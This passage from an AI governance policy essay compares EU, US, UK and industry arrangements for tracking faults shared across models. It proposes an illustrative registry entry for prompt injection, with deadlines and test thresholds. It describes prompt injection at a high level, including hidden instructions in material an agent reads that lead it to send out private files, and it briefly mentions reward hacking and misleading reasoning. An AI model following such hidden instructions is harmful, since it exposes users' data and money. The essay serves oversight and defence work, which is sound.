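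In June 2026 President Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that the government's actions amount to licensing in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited a release at the government's request.

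Thirty days is enough to test a new model for a known fault, but not to research one that nobody understands. Officials who see several companies' models in a row could notice a recurring fault if someone compares the results. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone does, because in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that a government can act against a hosted model within days. But the government acted against one company, and a company in that position will ask why its rivals can keep selling models with the same weakness.

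Britain's AI Security Institute has a better way of funding research. It uses public money to test models and study how they fail, and it can publish on openly available models without a developer's permission, as it did in its work on reward hacking. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers, with contributions from other governments, companies and charities.

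Public money matters here for the same reason it did with reactors. Suppose a study of a shared fault costs $10 million and would be worth $3 million to each of ten developers. Together they would gain $30 million, but none would pay for the study alone. The British institute can pay for such a study, but it works with developers by agreement and cannot make them use the result.

### Sharing between competitors

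OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum also has a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research.

An engineer at one company can therefore warn engineers at another about an attack without publishing it. A warning may be enough if the fault has a known remedy. But the agreement covers only members, and each company decides how to respond to a warning. Because the exchange is confidential, outsiders also cannot easily find out how long a shared fault has gone uncorrected.

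Competition law constrains this kind of cooperation. Rivals that agree on what to sell, when to release it or how much to spend may be restricting competition, even if they do so for a good reason. Sharing a technical warning is much less risky. In 2014 the American competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of information about computer security was unlikely to break the law, mainly because the information is technical and does not concern prices or business plans.

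An agreement to avoid a profitable technique is a harder case. If developers promised each other not to build models whose reasoning nobody can read, they would give up a possible saving in computing costs, and customers might pay more. A competition authority could accept this on safety grounds, but the companies could not be sure in advance. They would face less legal risk if a public body heard the evidence and set the limit for everyone, because each company could then comply without making a deal with its rivals. Companies would still have to avoid discussing prices and release plans at meetings with the regulator, such as those of the European taskforce.

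### Reports from outside the companies

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a way for outsiders to report flaws in AI models. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers have long reported flaws privately to software makers and published them after the makers had time to fix them. AI researchers often have no such route. They may not know whom to tell, and a company may close their account or threaten legal action for breaking its terms of use while testing.

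The proposal has three parts. Researchers would report flaws in a standard format, so that developers could reproduce and rank them. Developers would run programmes that accept reports on a wide range of flaws, and would protect researchers who act in good faith. A coordinating body would pass each report to everyone it may concern. This last part matters most for shared risks. Someone who finds an attack on one company's model often has reason to think it works on others, but telling six companies separately is slow, and some may never answer.

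Publishing a shared flaw can help attackers, and a flaw in many models is more useful to them than a flaw in one. A public list should therefore describe the cause of each flaw, and a private annex should hold the working attacks. Stating that models confuse instructions with data does little harm, since the NCSC has already explained it publicly. But if a text makes five companies' agents send out private files, publishing it before those companies have had a chance to respond would be reckless.

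Secrecy can also do harm, as the committee's withheld letter on core melting showed. A time limit reduces that harm, because a company cannot keep the flaw hidden indefinitely by doing nothing. The European panel would need a clearer rule on secrecy. Its advice can stay unpublished to protect business secrets or the EU's strategic interests, but an unrepaired flaw does not obviously fall under either.

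Longpre and colleagues' proposal would greatly improve the first stage, in which someone raises a problem. It would help less with problems that no company can fix. Software makers usually answer a report with a patch and can then close the report. Nobody has a patch that removes the cause of prompt injection, so someone would have to keep the issue open after the secrecy ended.

Set side by side, the arrangements answer the six questions as follows:

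| Question | EU panel and AI Office | US center and June order | UK institute | Frontier Model Forum | Longpre and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can raise an issue? | A majority of the panel, by alert; others through reporting channels | Government testers | The institute's researchers | Member companies | Anyone who finds a flaw |
| Who must answer? | The AI Office, within two weeks of a complete alert | Developers, as far as they have agreed | Developers, as far as they have agreed | Nobody outside the members | Developers that run a reporting programme |
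| Who pays for research? | The EU, for tasks the AI Office requests | The government | The government and its partners | Members, partly through a fund | Mostly the finder |
| What applies meanwhile? | Existing legal duties | Whatever the developer accepts, unless the government restricts the model | The developer's own measures | Each member's own measures | Temporary secrecy |
| Who declares it resolved? | The AI Office or the Commission, case by case | Nobody, for a shared cause | Nobody, for a shared cause | Each company | Each developer |
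| Must released models change? | Yes, if the Commission uses its powers | Not under the order, but export controls forced one withdrawal | No | No | No |

The British institute, the forum and the proposed outside reports could supply evidence that the AI Office lacks. But only the AI Office has both a duty to answer a warning and the power to change models in use, so it is the most natural place in this group to keep a list.

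### Updates, released copies and missing licences

An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can change the model or the rules around it for all users at once. Limiting what its agents may do can take only an afternoon. A reactor owner who needed bigger sump screens had to design them, shut down the plant and send workers into the containment. The cost of a backfit, which did much to delay changes at reactors, is therefore a weaker excuse for delay in AI.

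A quick update can, however, create new faults and break products that businesses built on the old version. A developer should test a change to a shared defence as carefully as it would test a new model. It may also have to keep the old version running for customers who need time to switch.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run a copy. The developer cannot update those copies. Article 93 gives the Commission power to order a recall, but a company that recalls published weights can only take down its own file and ask others to do the same. Inspectors could locate a reactor with a bad relay, but nobody knows where all the copies of a popular open model are, and some users will have altered theirs.

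Companies that offer open models as a service can still add protections, and so can the makers of the software through which agents reach email or bank accounts. For prompt injection, these protections may matter more than changes to the weights, since the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A list that covers open models should show separately which new releases have a remedy, which hosted services have added one, and which copies a remedy cannot reach.

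A bigger legal difference is that in most countries an AI developer needs no licence to release a model. An American licensing board could ask why a plant should run while a generic issue was open, because the owner needed its permission. Without a licence, there is no hearing at which someone can ask that question about a model, and no document to which an authority can attach a condition. The EU's power to restrict a model comes closest, but the regulator usually has to begin a case. At River Bend, the appeal board required the regulator's staff to explain an open issue before the plant could run. For AI, a legislature could instead require each developer to publish, with every release, what it has done about each entry on the list, without creating a full licensing system.

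### An illustrative entry for prompt injection

The entry below is an illustration. No agency has adopted it, and its numbers and dates are only examples.

| Part of the entry | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Statement | A language model may follow instructions hidden in material it reads for a user, because it receives instructions and data as one sequence. |
| Models affected | All language models that read text from outsiders. Agents that can also reach private data, send messages or spend money come first. |
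| Missing evidence | How often defences fail against attackers who adapt to them; which attacks work on several developers' models; whether any design can reliably separate instructions from data. |
| Interim measure | After reading outside text, an agent needs a person's approval before it sends private data, spends money or deletes files. |
| Owner | A named official at the AI Office. A member of the scientific panel checks the work and receives payment for it. |
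| Deadline | Developers supply comparable test results within six months. The owner proposes a requirement, or explains in public why there is none, within twelve. |
| Closing test | For each model, attackers who know the defence succeed in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts. Developers also confirm that every agent service they still run has the defence. |
| Reopening trigger | A new kind of attack beats a defence that passed; agents gain a power or type of input that the tests did not cover; or someone finds an error in the tests. |

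The closing test is demanding but feasible. By the 3/N rule, testers would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success. If an automated attempt takes a minute, a hundred computers could finish in five hours. Gathering comparable evidence about a shutdown system from a single reactor would have taken thousands of years.

Someone who made 1,000 independent attempts against a model that only just passed would have almost a 10 percent chance of getting through. The owner might therefore close the entry for agents that only search and summarise, and keep the approval rule for those that can move money. The attempts would not really be independent, since many would be variations on the same idea, so the entry requires attackers who know the defence and adapt to it, and it can be reopened.

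That rule has a drawback too, because people buy agents to avoid supervising every step. A user who is asked for approval fifty times a day will soon agree without reading. The interim measure therefore covers only a few kinds of action, and developers should report how often users approve a harmful request in tests. If users nearly always approve, the measure protects very little and the owner should replace it before the deadline.

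The entry also treats finding a defence and putting it into use as separate steps, which the reactor committee's list does not. A good research paper would supply some of the missing evidence but would not close the issue.

### Keeping a list current

Models change much faster than reactors, so a list could be out of date as soon as it was published. OpenAI released Astra between the attack on Hugging Face and the European panel's special meeting. At that speed, no one could keep a list of every fault of every model up to date.

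A list of causes would age more slowly. Prompt injection has persisted through several generations of models. Other entries might last only a year. For instance, if developers stopped using the training setting that made a model's reasoning misleading, that part of the problem could disappear. Every six months, the owner could test the newest models against each entry and remove any entry whose cause had disappeared.

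The delay over sump screens showed that a slow agency is a greater danger than a fast industry. Companies might also cite a problem's place on a list as proof that somebody was dealing with it when nobody was. A deadline helps only if missing it has a consequence. One simple consequence would be a stricter interim measure, such as removing an agent's access to private data altogether. Developers and the official who had to defend the stricter rule to them would then both have a reason to supply evidence on time.

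The list should also be short enough for the staff to handle. The NRC soon had to narrow its own first list, and in October 2026 the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). An AI Office with limited staff might begin with three or four entries and add no more until each has an owner.

A European list would still leave out much of the world. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. Such a body could compare models from several countries and share the cost of research, but the American government, which has jurisdiction over most of the leading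 developers, opposes international regulation.

Voluntary promises have been easier to get. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), published on 10 November, acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed a separate Paris Call and promised ways to shut down their systems. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the Call lacked any means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. In December, several of the same companies, with Google and Nvidia, agreed to ten principles of responsible development that a British foundation had drafted (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

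A shutdown mechanism is worth having, and companies that have made a public promise may find it harder to ignore a later request. But a company can keep a promise about its own systems without learning whether another company's model has the same fault. The AI Office could now ask developers that sell in Europe for that comparison. It could publish the first few entries without a treaty, although it could not make an American agency use them or reach someone elsewhere who had already downloaded a model.
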